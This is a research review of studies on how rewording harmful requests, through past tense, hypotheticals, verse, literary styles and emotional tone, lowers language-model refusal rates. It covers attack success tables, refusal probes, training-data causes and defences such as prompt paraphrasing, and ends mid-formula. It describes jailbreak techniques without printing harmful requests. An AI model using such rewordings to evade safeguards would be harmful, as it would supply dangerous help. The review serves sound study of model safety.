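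The surest way to show that a pattern in the training data causes a behaviour is to change the data and retrain the model. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) did this with Tülu 3, a model trained on the collection from which Shaib and colleagues drew their tasks. Tülu 3 tends to add a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct", to its answers to two-part maths questions. The model never produced the phrase after the researchers deleted it from the training examples, and produced it less often when they instead mixed in more examples without it. A similar test for refusals would add refused requests to the step-by-step training data, retrain OLMo-2 and check whether the added text still lowered the refusal rate.

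## Why does the grammatical form of a request change whether a model refuses it?

Shaib and colleagues put other text around harmful requests but left the requests unchanged. Other researchers have changed the grammar of the requests themselves, for example from a command to a question. Models refuse the reworded requests less often, even though the new wording creates no garden path and the answers show that the models interpreted them correctly.

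### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm. The researchers tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if a language model acting as judge labelled at least one answer a jailbreak. They repeated the test with questions about the future. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with GPT-4 as the judge in every column but the last.

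| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense, judged by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 11 | 27 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 53 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 25 | 74 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 61 | 88 | 65 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 56 | 78 | 50 |

The last column shows how much the success rates depend on the judge. Repeated attempts also raised the rates, but a single past-tense rewording worked for 57% of the requests to GPT-4o.

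The past tense worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these requests contain telltale words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal in any tense.

They offer two explanations for why the past tense works better than the future. Developers may have trained models to refuse more requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or models may treat a question about history as more innocent. The second would be a reasonable assumption about many questions, but it doesn't excuse an answer that someone could use to cause harm today. (The instructions that the study prints for the future-tense rewordings actually ask for the past tense, presumably because of a copying error, so it isn't clear exactly how the researchers produced them.)

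The results for OpenAI's o1 models are especially informative because these models reason before answering. In successful jailbreaks, the reasoning summary typically described the request as potentially harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was about the past. The o1 models' answers also tended to be less specific than other models', so the 78% success rate for o1-preview probably overstates the danger. OpenAI's separate filter in front of these models had a similar weakness, blocking 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

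All of these models are now old. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreak methods. Their version of the past-tense method succeeded 83.9% of the time on GPT-4o, close to the original 88%. They also ran every method on ten models, including GPT-5.1. Methods that only rephrase a request in ordinary language succeeded 39.3% of the time on average, less than any other type. That average covers three methods and several older models, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-5.1 handles the past tense. In *PAST2HARM*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) reports success rates of 67% to 100% on three image generators, using a version of the past-tense method that adapts over several turns.

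The leading closed models seem to resist simple rewording much better. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with a single persuasive rewording of each request. The rewording succeeded 0.4% of the time against Fable 5, 3.0% against Opus 4.8 and 7.6% against the newer Fable 5.1. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Franco changed the persuasive framing of each request rather than its grammar, and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judges agreed.

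### Eight grammatical forms

A past-tense rewording usually changes two things at once, because it turns a command into a question as well as changing the tense. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated the two. They used the same 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. All of these were commands (the imperative form), and Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each one in seven other forms:

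- a statement
- a hypothetical, which linguists call the conditional
- a nominalised version, in which a noun replaces a verb, as "the arrival of the train" replaces "the train arrived"
- a question in the present, past or future tense, or in the passive voice

The test covered 16 open models, two sizes from each of eight families. Each model answered every version of a request ten times, including the original command, and an attack counted as a success if any of the ten answers was harmful. WildGuard, a model built to detect harmful answers, scored them.

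All 16 models were most vulnerable to hypothetical requests, which had success rates between 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B) higher than commands. This makes it unlikely that developers had covered hypothetical requests especially well, an assumption behind Andriushchenko and Flammarion's first explanation. Turning a command into a present-tense question raised the success rate, and putting the question in the past tense raised it further, so the past-tense effect comes partly from asking a question.

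Picking the worst of several forms after seeing the results can exaggerate a difference. That is less of a concern here because the same form was worst for every model.

The exact rates are less certain. The researchers checked 120 of WildGuard's verdicts and agreed with 110. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled an answer a refusal when the researchers considered it compliance, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher. They checked only samples of the machine-written rewordings, and some rewordings may ask for something slightly different from the original request. The requests were all in English, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters.

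### Does the model still recognise the harm?

A model might answer a hypothetical request because the wording keeps it from detecting the harm. Klerings and colleagues tested this with a simple probe. In each layer, they averaged the model's internal states over all the tokens of a request. They then averaged these results over many harmful commands to get a typical harmful state, μ_harmful, and did the same for harmless commands. A new request with state h gets the score

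s(h) = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

where cos measures how closely two states point in the same direction. If the score averaged over all layers is zero or above, the probe classifies the request as harmful.

The researchers built the probe from 70% of the commands and tested it on the remaining requests in all eight forms. It was right about 70% of the time in every form, although attack success varied widely from form to form. They conclude that the models still represent the harm when the grammar changes, and that the failure occurs between recognising harm and refusing.

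*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports the idea that recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are different steps. A model's internal states at the end of a user's instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. Its states a few tokens later, at the markers added by the chat format, grouped by whether the model refused. The two groupings did not always match. In a task designed to tell the two signals apart, strengthening one had the opposite effect from strengthening the other.

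The probe results alone are weaker evidence. An accuracy of 70% is modest when guessing gives 50%, although the harmless requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones. Accuracy could also stay the same even if hypothetical wording made every request look more harmless, because the probe would miss more harmful requests but raise fewer false alarms.

The models' behaviour changed in much this way. The next table shows how Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model that Klerings and colleagues examined more closely, responded when given each request once.

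| Form | Harmful requests answered, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 |
| Hypothetical | 24 | 8 |
| Nominalised | 21 | 13 |
| Present question | 11 | 16 |
| Past question | 17 | 17 |
| Future question | 12 | 16 |
| Passive question | 10 | 8 |

The model was more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests when they were phrased as questions or hypotheticals rather than commands. Measuring probe accuracy separately for harmful and harmless requests would show whether these phrasings made the harm itself harder to detect.

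### A feature for commands

To find out what else refusal depends on, Klerings and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B for sparse autoencoder features that affect it. They relied on earlier work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal state. The further the state lies along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. Let R be that distance. For each feature i in the first five layers, the researchers estimated how much strengthening it would raise R:

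RGᵢ = dᵢ · ∇R

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, and ∇R is the change to the state that would raise R fastest. The more closely the two line up, the more the feature promotes refusal. The researchers calculated this on harmful hypotheticals that the model had answered, because these were close to the threshold for refusal.

They then discarded features that were equally active for commands and hypotheticals in a separate collection of ordinary text. From the 50 highest-scoring features left in each layer, they hand-picked those whose labels concerned grammar or phrasing. The most effective was a feature for imperative verbs and other expressions of command.

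The model had answered 97 harmful requests that were not phrased as commands. When the researchers strengthened the imperative feature, it refused all 97. When they strengthened random features by the same amount, it refused only 18% on average. Strengthening features for instructions had a similar effect in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, turning 97% and 98% of answers into refusals, respectively.

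Weakening the imperative feature had much less effect. Gemma had refused all 100 harmful commands, and with the feature weakened it still refused 77 and gave harmful answers to only 8. Grammatical form is therefore only one of several things that affect refusal, and a request's harmfulness can still lead to a refusal when the imperative feature is weak.

Klerings and colleagues compare this to a soft "and" condition, in which a model refuses when a request is both harmful and worded as a command. Strengthening the feature also made Gemma refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless requests it had previously answered, depending on their form, but these requests resembled harmful ones. Three other models refused almost no everyday commands, so the imperative form isn't enough by itself to cause refusal. However, that test didn't strengthen the feature, so it doesn't show whether strengthening it enough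 would make a model refuse everyday commands too.

The random features are also a lenient comparison, because the researchers chose the imperative feature partly because it raises R. A fairer comparison would use features that raise R just as much but have nothing to do with grammar. The researchers added the feature at every token of the request, at one and a half times its maximum activity, which is far more than an ordinary command would produce. The experiment shows that the feature can cause a refusal, but not that the model answers hypotheticals because the feature is absent. To test that, the researchers could use activation patching to set the feature in a hypothetical to its level in the matching command.

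It is also unclear whether the feature is purely grammatical. Some of the other features that restored refusals had labels such as "phrases that suggest actions or instructions". Refusal may depend on how plainly a text asks for instructions, which is partly a matter of meaning.

### Commands in the training data

Klerings and colleagues next examined the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3. They checked whether the last sentence of each user's prompt was a command or a question. Depending on the dataset, 59% to 87% were commands, and 96% to 97% of the sentences were in the active voice. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, differences between grammatical forms appeared after the first stage of fine-tuning. Later stages increased them for some forms and reduced them for others.

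This imbalance doesn't explain the refusals by itself. Most commands in the data are harmless tasks, so they should teach a model to obey commands. The form of the requests that the model learns to refuse is more likely to matter. In the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 data, the safety examples were more evenly divided between commands and questions than the other examples were. The researchers argue that the imbalance in the other examples outweighed this. But they didn't count hypotheticals, the form in which every model failed most, and these may be rare even among the safety examples.

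### Retraining on more varied requests

To test whether the data causes the problem, Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no safety training. They trained three versions using a tenth of Tulu 3's first-stage data. One version's training data had no safety examples. For the other two, safety examples made up 1% of the data, written either all as commands or in a mixture of grammatical forms. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which at least one of ten answers was harmful.

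| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Hypothetical | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Nominalised | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

The researchers summarise this as a cut in the worst-case rate from 85% to 8%, but both figures are for requests phrased as hypotheticals. With safety examples in mixed forms, the worst case was the plain command, at 23%. The average over the eight forms still fell from about 41% to 11.5%, so varying the safety examples clearly helped.

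The model's responses to commands probably became less safe because the mixed version contained fewer examples of refused commands, while most of the other training data still taught the model to obey commands. Klerings and colleagues think that training on more of the data might reduce this side effect.

The imbalance they propose in the safety examples can't be the only cause, because much of the difference between forms existed before the model was trained on those examples. The first column shows that, without any safety examples, the model gave harmful answers to 90% of the hypotheticals but only 38% of the commands. A command may be harder to fulfil than a hypothetical question on the same subject.

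The second column shows that refusals spread unevenly from one grammatical form to another. Safety examples phrased as commands eliminated harmful answers to commands and nearly eliminated them for statements. They lowered the rate of harmful answers to present-tense questions from 69% to 38% but hardly affected the rate for hypotheticals.

The mixed version lost little general ability compared with the commands-only version. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.7 to 62.9, and its scores on tests of mathematics, common sense and following instructions rose slightly. Klerings and colleagues limited the safety examples to 1% so that the model wouldn't refuse too much, but they don't report how often the retrained model refused harmless requests.

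Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, with varying amounts of ordinary conversation mixed into the training data, and tested it on another 50. They also measured how often it refused harmless requests on similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
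| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A model can learn to refuse past-tense requests it hasn't seen before, but in this experiment, it lost the weakness completely only when it also refused at least a fifth of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more training data would improve the trade-off.

Klerings and colleagues see their retraining mainly as a test of the cause. They doubt that anyone could balance a dataset for everything that might affect refusal. But two existing defences that don't target grammar also failed to solve the problem.

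### Why safety training covers less than ability

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed a more general explanation called mismatched generalisation. A model acquires its abilities from a huge, varied collection of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller, narrower one, so it can carry out some requests unlike any it has learned to refuse. Their clearest example was a request converted into a computer encoding. The largest models could read the encoding, but their safety training probably contained few requests in it.

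They distinguished mismatched generalisation from competing objectives, in which a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe. A prompt that contains only the request, in unusual grammar, fits mismatched generalisation better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same idea as safety training that overfits to the patterns in its examples, and tests it by combining attacks that models can resist individually.

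Andriushchenko and Flammarion also attribute the past-tense effect to mismatched generalisation, and one of their comparisons supports this. GPT-4o resisted an already known attack much better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it resisted the new past-tense attack somewhat worse. The known attack, which used computer-optimised strings of characters to break refusals, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. The past tense succeeded on 47% and 65% respectively, according to the same judge.

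A grammatical gap in safety training is still surprising, because people use questions and hypotheticals all the time, and refusals learned in English carry over reasonably well to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest, but didn't test, that a model represents the same request similarly in two languages but has to represent different tenses differently. If the probe results of Klerings and colleagues are right, the representation of harm changes little between grammatical forms, so the difference in refusals must come from something else that refusal depends on.

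Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't fix mismatched generalisation and may make it worse, because a model with more abilities needs broader safety training. They call for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Klerings and colleagues found that the gap between commands and the worst form was wider in the larger model for Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek, but not for the other five families.

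## Do difficult or ornate phrasings make jailbreaks more effective?

Nobody appears to have published a test of garden-path sentences as jailbreaks. Studies of garden-path sentences use harmless examples, and studies of jailbreaks change other things about a request, such as its tense, tone or literary form. The closest evidence comes from harmful requests that researchers rewrote as poems or in emotional language. Some of these rewrites greatly increase the attack success rate, but it is less clear whether this is because they are hard to read.

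### Why a misread request rarely becomes a jailbreak

Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, a jailbreak attack seeks an on-topic response to the original request, so the model has to work out that request from the reworded version. If it misparses the rewording, it will tend to answer a different question, which is of little use to the attacker.

Difficult wording can therefore affect an attack in two opposite ways:

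P(success) = P(model understands) × P(model complies, given that it understands)

Suppose a model always understands a plainly worded request and complies 5% of the time. If harder wording reduces comprehension to 60%, and the model still complies with 5% of the requests it understands, the attack will succeed 3% of the time. If the harder wording also raises that compliance rate to 50%, the attack will succeed 30% of the time. The attack success rate is the product of comprehension and compliance, so it can't show which one changed. Researchers could measure comprehension separately by also asking the model to restate the request in plain words.

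The formula assumes that an answer to the wrong question never helps the attacker, which isn't quite true. A request that remains ambiguous even when read in full may have a harmless reading and a harmful one, and an answer to the harmless one may also help an attacker who meant the harmful one. But a model that answers the harmless reading has parsed the request correctly.

### When a separate filter does the misreading

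The argument so far assumes that one model both reads the request and decides whether to refuse it. Many chatbots also use a second model as a filter to check the request, the answer or both. If the filter misparses a harmful request and lets it through, that misreading helps the jailbreak succeed, provided the main model reads the request correctly and its safety training fails to make it refuse.

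A filter that checks the model's answers should be harder to mislead this way, because the answers are usually in plain prose even when the request is oddly worded.

OpenAI's filter for its o1 models missed many more past-tense requests than direct ones, so a filter can be sensitive to wording. But past-tense questions are easy to parse, so this result is poor evidence that the filter misread them. A better test would give a filter the same request with and without garden-path phrasing and check whether it classifies the two versions differently.

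In a May 2026 report in The Indian Express, an Anthropic spokesperson said of the company's layers of protection, "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." Such layers protect best if they have different weaknesses. If the filter and the main model were trained on similar examples of harmful requests, the same unusual wording might get past both.

### Harmful requests in verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested 25 models from nine companies in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025). They wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request. They also used DeepSeek R1 to turn 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, into English verse. They gave each model each prompt once.

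Three open models judged the answers by majority vote. People also labelled 600 of the roughly 60,000 answers, and the researchers report that these labels agreed strongly with the judges' verdicts. They say their success rates are probably a lower bound, although they note that model judges tend to label too many answers unsafe.

The hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The automatic conversions succeeded 43.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the same requests in prose. The automatic conversions are better evidence about style because they cover many more requests and have a matched baseline. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) notes that the poetry study was a preprint without peer review.

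The effect varied widely between companies. Verse raised the success rate from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. It lowered the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2.3% to 0.6%. "Universal" in the paper's title is therefore too strong.

Bisconti and colleagues also report that smaller models resisted the poems better than larger ones from the same company. One of their explanations is that small models can't work out what the figurative language is asking for. If so, misreading would protect a model, as the formula predicts. On the hand-written poems, however, the difference between GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 amounts to zero, one and two successes out of 20. The automatic conversions give a firmer comparison, and they don't support a general rule:

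| Attack success in verse, % | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Pro | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B and 120B | 23.3 | 8.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 49.6 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3 32B and Max | 69.1 | 55.4 |

In the last three pairs, the smaller model was more vulnerable. Models from the same company can also differ in safety training, so size alone is weak evidence of whether a model understood the poem. The study didn't have the models paraphrase the poems, which would have tested the explanation directly.

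### What in a poem weakens refusal?

A poem has rhyme and rhythm, often replaces explicit words with metaphors, may tell a story, and is longer than a plain request. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of these differences matter in one model, Qwen3-14B with thinking switched off. On almost the same set of requests, the model gave unsafe answers to 46.9% of the poems and 10.4% of the prose versions.

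Researchers took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, removed one poetic device at a time from the poems and added it to the prose. On average, a change altered the safety verdict in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme led to refusals for 5 of 30 previously successful poems, and adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 prose refusals into unsafe answers. The researchers attribute those seven changes to vocabulary, because making the lines rhyme had meant replacing explicitly harmful words.

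They then moved the explicit words from the prose versions into the poems. This consistently changed whether the model refused, while substituting moderately neutral words did not. The model seems to have relied partly on telltale words. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspected the same when putting requests in the past tense worked less well for some kinds of request.

Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that poems succeed through accumulated irregularities and the loss of explicit vocabulary, not through any single device. The evidence for vocabulary is stronger than the evidence for accumulation. The researchers tested only 30 pairs and had no control with an equally large but unpoetic edit, so a 16% change might result from any rewording.

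They also examined the model's attention to the prompt while it wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer. They summarised this in 72 numbers, one for each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of layers and six kinds of word in the prompt. Using these numbers, a probe could tell verse from prose 98.5% of the time, but could tell whether the answer was unsafe only about two thirds of the time.

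The researchers take this to mean that the model recognises the poetic form and still fails to refuse. Earlier probes similarly suggested that a model can represent harm without refusing. But the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and attention to punctuation was the strongest indicator of the format, so the probe may have detected little more than the layout. The probe also used only attention data, so a clearer sign of refusal could exist elsewhere in the model.

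### Elaborate forms with a task attached

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five other literary and scholarly forms, including bureaucratic prose and archaic theological language. Across 31 models, direct requests succeeded 3.8% of the time, while rewritten requests succeeded between 36.8% (stream of consciousness) and 64.7% (theological language) of the time. Rewritten requests had the lowest average success rate against Anthropic's models, at 16.7%, and averaged about 42% against OpenAI's.

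These forms are harder to read than an ordinary question, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. Every rewritten prompt also gave the model an analytical task, such as interpreting a text, whose solution would contain the harmful information. The researchers added this task to create competing objectives as well as mismatched generalisation. The much higher rate for OpenAI's models here than on the poems might suggest that the added task matters, but it might also reflect the different models and rewriting methods in the two studies.

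*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) has the same problem. Its prompts combined a fictional story with an analytical task, and they succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models.

Overlapping groups of researchers wrote all of these literary studies, and they mostly used similar panels of judges. The absolute rates would be more convincing if independent researchers replicated them with other judges.

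### Tone of voice

A request can also have an unusual style without being hard to read. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) phrased harmful requests from three public datasets in one of eleven tones, such as fearful, curious, polite or threatening. They did this with both fixed templates and freer rewrites by GPT-4.1. They then tested 16 models on these requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers.

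They found that rewording requests raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the success rate on requests from the HarmBench dataset rose from 7.0% with neutral wording to 64.5% with the freer rewrites. The average on HarmBench across all 16 models rose from about 10% to 36%.

The results for individual tones look very different. On HarmBench, the average success rate was 13.8% for the curious tone, 13.2% for the fearful and 12.2% for the compassionate, but below 5% for the angry, threatening and reproachful tones. The average over all eleven tones was about 7%, lower than the 10% for neutral wording.

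Both sets of figures could be right if the headline rates count a request as a success whenever any of the eleven tones worked. Panda and Rai suggest this by writing that "at least one linguistic style" can get past a model's safeguards. The headline rates would then compare eleven attempts with one, and extra attempts raise a success rate even when tone makes no difference. The two tables may also use different denominators. Either way, the jump from 10% to 36% is not a fair estimate of the effect of changing tone.

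The ranking of the tones is more informative because the comparison between them is fair. Requests that sounded frightened, curious or kind worked better than hostile ones. A frightened question is no harder to parse than a threatening one, so difficulty doesn't explain the ranking. The researchers suggest that models associate some tones with legitimate requests for help. This explanation is plausible but untested.

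### Are real jailbreak attempts more complicated?

In all of these experiments, researchers decided how to reword the requests. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked instead at what users write. They gathered 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, including some from hacking events where people set out to break models, and measured about 104,000 of the conversations in detail.

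No single number captures how complex a text is, so they used several:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Length | Number of words and similar counts |
| Type-token ratio | Variety of vocabulary: different words divided by total words |
| Compression ratio | How much repetition the text contains |
| Readability | Estimated reading level, from several standard formulas |
| Average surprisal | How unpredictable the text is to a small model, Gemma 3 1B |
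| Word frequencies | How far the mix of common and rare words departs from the usual pattern |
| Tokens per byte | How efficiently a model's vocabulary can encode the text |
| Cognitive load | How many people and things the reader must keep in mind |
| Coherence | How much each turn has in common with earlier ones |

With so many messages, even trivial differences are statistically significant. The researchers therefore relied on Cliff's delta, a measure of how large a difference is:

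δ = P(x > y) − P(x < y)

Here x and y are the values for random messages from one group and the other, respectively. A δ of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means every message in the first group scores higher than every message in the second. They treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

They compared successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful ones and normal conversations on every measure, for a total of 36 comparisons. Only three differences exceeded the threshold, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. Successful jailbreaks were longer (δ = 0.20), had less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and scored lower on the compression measure (−0.16). A δ of 0.20 means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen successful jailbreak is longer than a randomly chosen normal conversation 60% of the time. The difference in length may explain the other two, since longer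 texts in the data tended to score lower on both measures.

The comparison most relevant to effectiveness, between successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, showed no difference in complexity above the threshold. By these measures, more complex attempts didn't work noticeably better.

The main weakness is how Creo and colleagues identified jailbreaks. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the user's and the model's sides of each conversation. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both sides scored above 0.5, an unsuccessful one if only the user's did, and normal otherwise.

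This method can't detect what the user wanted. It classifies an abusive but harmless exchange as a jailbreak and a politely worded request for dangerous instructions as normal. A harmful request in verse would also count as normal if it contained no offensive words. The study therefore leaves out many of the ornate jailbreaks the poetry experiments tested, so its result doesn't contradict theirs.

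The measures also don't capture the kind of difficulty in a garden-path sentence. The deer sentence is short and uses common words, so a readability formula would probably rate it as easy. Its one surprising word would hardly change the average surprisal of a long message.

The researchers conclude that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks get in practice. Another possibility is that users had no reason to write anything more complicated, because simple attempts often worked or someone had already shared a working prompt.

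### Linguistic ambiguity in Strata-Sword

*Strata-Sword* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) includes complexity in a safety benchmark. It divides "reasoning complexity" into three parts. Logical depth is the number of reasoning steps needed to work out the request. Task overhead is the extra work around the request, such as interpreting code. Linguistic ambiguity covers metaphors, vague references, implicit requests and complicated syntax.

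Difficult or ornate phrasing is a much broader category than the ambiguities in garden-path sentences. One method in this category scrambles the word order, which leaves no grammatical sentence to parse.

The benchmark sorts 15 attack methods into three levels. Level 1 contains direct requests. Level 2 adds a small amount of one kind of complexity, and level 3 adds a large amount of one kind or combines two kinds. The table gives attack success rates in English for 7 of the 23 models.

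| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 17 | 44 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0 | 3 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 21 | 68 |
| Mistral Large | 30 | 26 | 81.5 |

Success rates rise steeply at level 3, but each level mixes all three kinds of complexity, so the table can't show how much of the rise comes from ambiguity. When Zhao and colleagues compared the methods within each level, the two that stood out at level 2 and the most effective one at level 3 all belonged to task overhead. Another method worked on nearly all the models they examined closely, but it combined scrambled wording with an added scenario, so it doesn't isolate ambiguity either.

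If anything, the benchmark suggests that giving a model another task weakens refusal more than making the request hard to read does. A fair test would need requests that differ only in their ambiguity, and a check that the model still understood them.

### Unfamiliar style, fiction or difficulty?

Three explanations for the success of ornate requests remain. The style may differ from that of the requests models have learned to refuse, which would be a version of mismatched generalisation. The fictional or scholarly setting may make the request seem harmless, or the wording may be so complex that the model fails to connect the request with harm. All three could be true at once, but they predict different results when only the style, the setting or the complexity changes.

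| Explanation | Comparison that would test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar style | The same request in prose and verse, with the same explicit words and no story | Partial: restoring explicit words changed refusals in one model |
| Fictional or scholarly setting | The same plain wording with and without the setting | None here: the studies change the wording as well |
| Complexity | The same words in an easy and a difficult structure, with a test of understanding | None for garden-path sentences |

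Complexity has the least support of the three. Emotional tones can change success rates without making a request harder to parse, and successful jailbreaks in real conversations were hardly more complex than failed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* adds some evidence from newer models. Fixed methods of disguising a request, such as encoding it or splitting it into pieces, succeeded in only 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5, while a single persuasive rewording succeeded more often against both.

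That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of phrasing either, because the fixed methods also included role-play and an encyclopedia format, and developers may have trained against well-known disguises. Still, the result shows that an odd or hard-to-read form is not enough by itself to jailbreak these two models. The study didn't test poems.

Each comparison in the table also needs a matching set of harmless requests, like the one Klerings and colleagues used, to show whether the style hides the harm or just makes a model less likely to refuse requests in general. The poetry study used only harmful requests.

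## What makes models more robust to difficult or unusual phrasing?

GPT-5 scored higher on garden-path sentences when it was allowed to think for longer, and safety training in varied grammatical forms made a model refuse more reworded requests. A model can also ask what an ambiguous sentence means. Developers who can't retrain a model, or who want extra protection, can change the text before the model reads it or check its inputs and outputs.

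### Rewriting the input

A second model can restate each prompt in plain words, so that the main model sees only the new version. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the method began as a defence against jailbreaks that add computer-generated nonsense to a request. Paraphrasing removes the nonsense while keeping the request. It also delays the main model's response and may drop details from a complicated prompt. In the Gemini test, though, the average quality score on harmless prompts was slightly higher with paraphrasing (0.305) than without it (0.287).

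Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared 16 defences on two small models. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The jailbreak column averages results across nine attack methods, each applied to 50 requests. The next column covers 200 harmful prompts with no jailbreak. The harmless questions come from XSTest and superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Defence | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Plain harmful prompts answered | Harmless questions refused | Seconds per response |
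|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 2.5% | 8.0% | 13.6 |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 0.7% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 41.5 |
| Stating the intent first (Intention Analysis) | 4.2% | 0.5% | 32.4% | 15.7 |
| Revising the answer (Aligner) | 4.2% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 93.5 |

Paraphrasing stopped nearly all the jailbreaks. None of the nine attacks changes only the grammar of a request, but two of them, PAIR and TAP, use a model to reword it repeatedly. Paraphrasing cut PAIR's success rate from 22% to 2% and TAP's from 40% to 2%.

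With this defence, however, the model refused a third of the harmless questions, took three times as long, and scored 47% instead of 76% on the usefulness of its answers. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) tested seven defences on seven models and also found that, for most models, the largest losses came from defences that modify the prompt, though some of these slightly improved GPT-4's accuracy.

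Paraphrasing also made the model answer more of the plain harmful prompts, about 13 of the 200 instead of 5. The other model, Qwen3.5 4B, also answered more of them, 10.4% instead of 3.7%. The rewriter may have softened some of the requests. Rewriting every request as a plain command might avoid this, since models refuse commands more reliably than other forms. But Gemma 2 2B also refused more harmless requests when they were phrased as commands than as questions, so using commands could increase the excess refusals.

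### When the rewriter misreads the sentence

Rewriting can fail on a garden path because the rewriter has to parse the sentence first. Suppose it receives "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." A good rewrite would be:

The man was hunting. Meanwhile, the deer ran into the woods.

A rewriter that has kept the wrong parse might produce this instead:

The man was hunting the deer, and it ran into the woods.

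The second version is fluent and has only one parse. A main model that reads it correctly will answer "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" The rewriter gave "ran" a new subject, "it", which removed the conflict that ruled out the first parse. The main model can't recover the original meaning however long it reasons, because nothing in its input indicates a mistake.

Let r be the share of sentences that the rewriter gets right, and c the share of questions that the main model answers correctly after a correct rewrite. If every wrong rewrite leads to a wrong answer, then

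accuracy with rewriting = r × c

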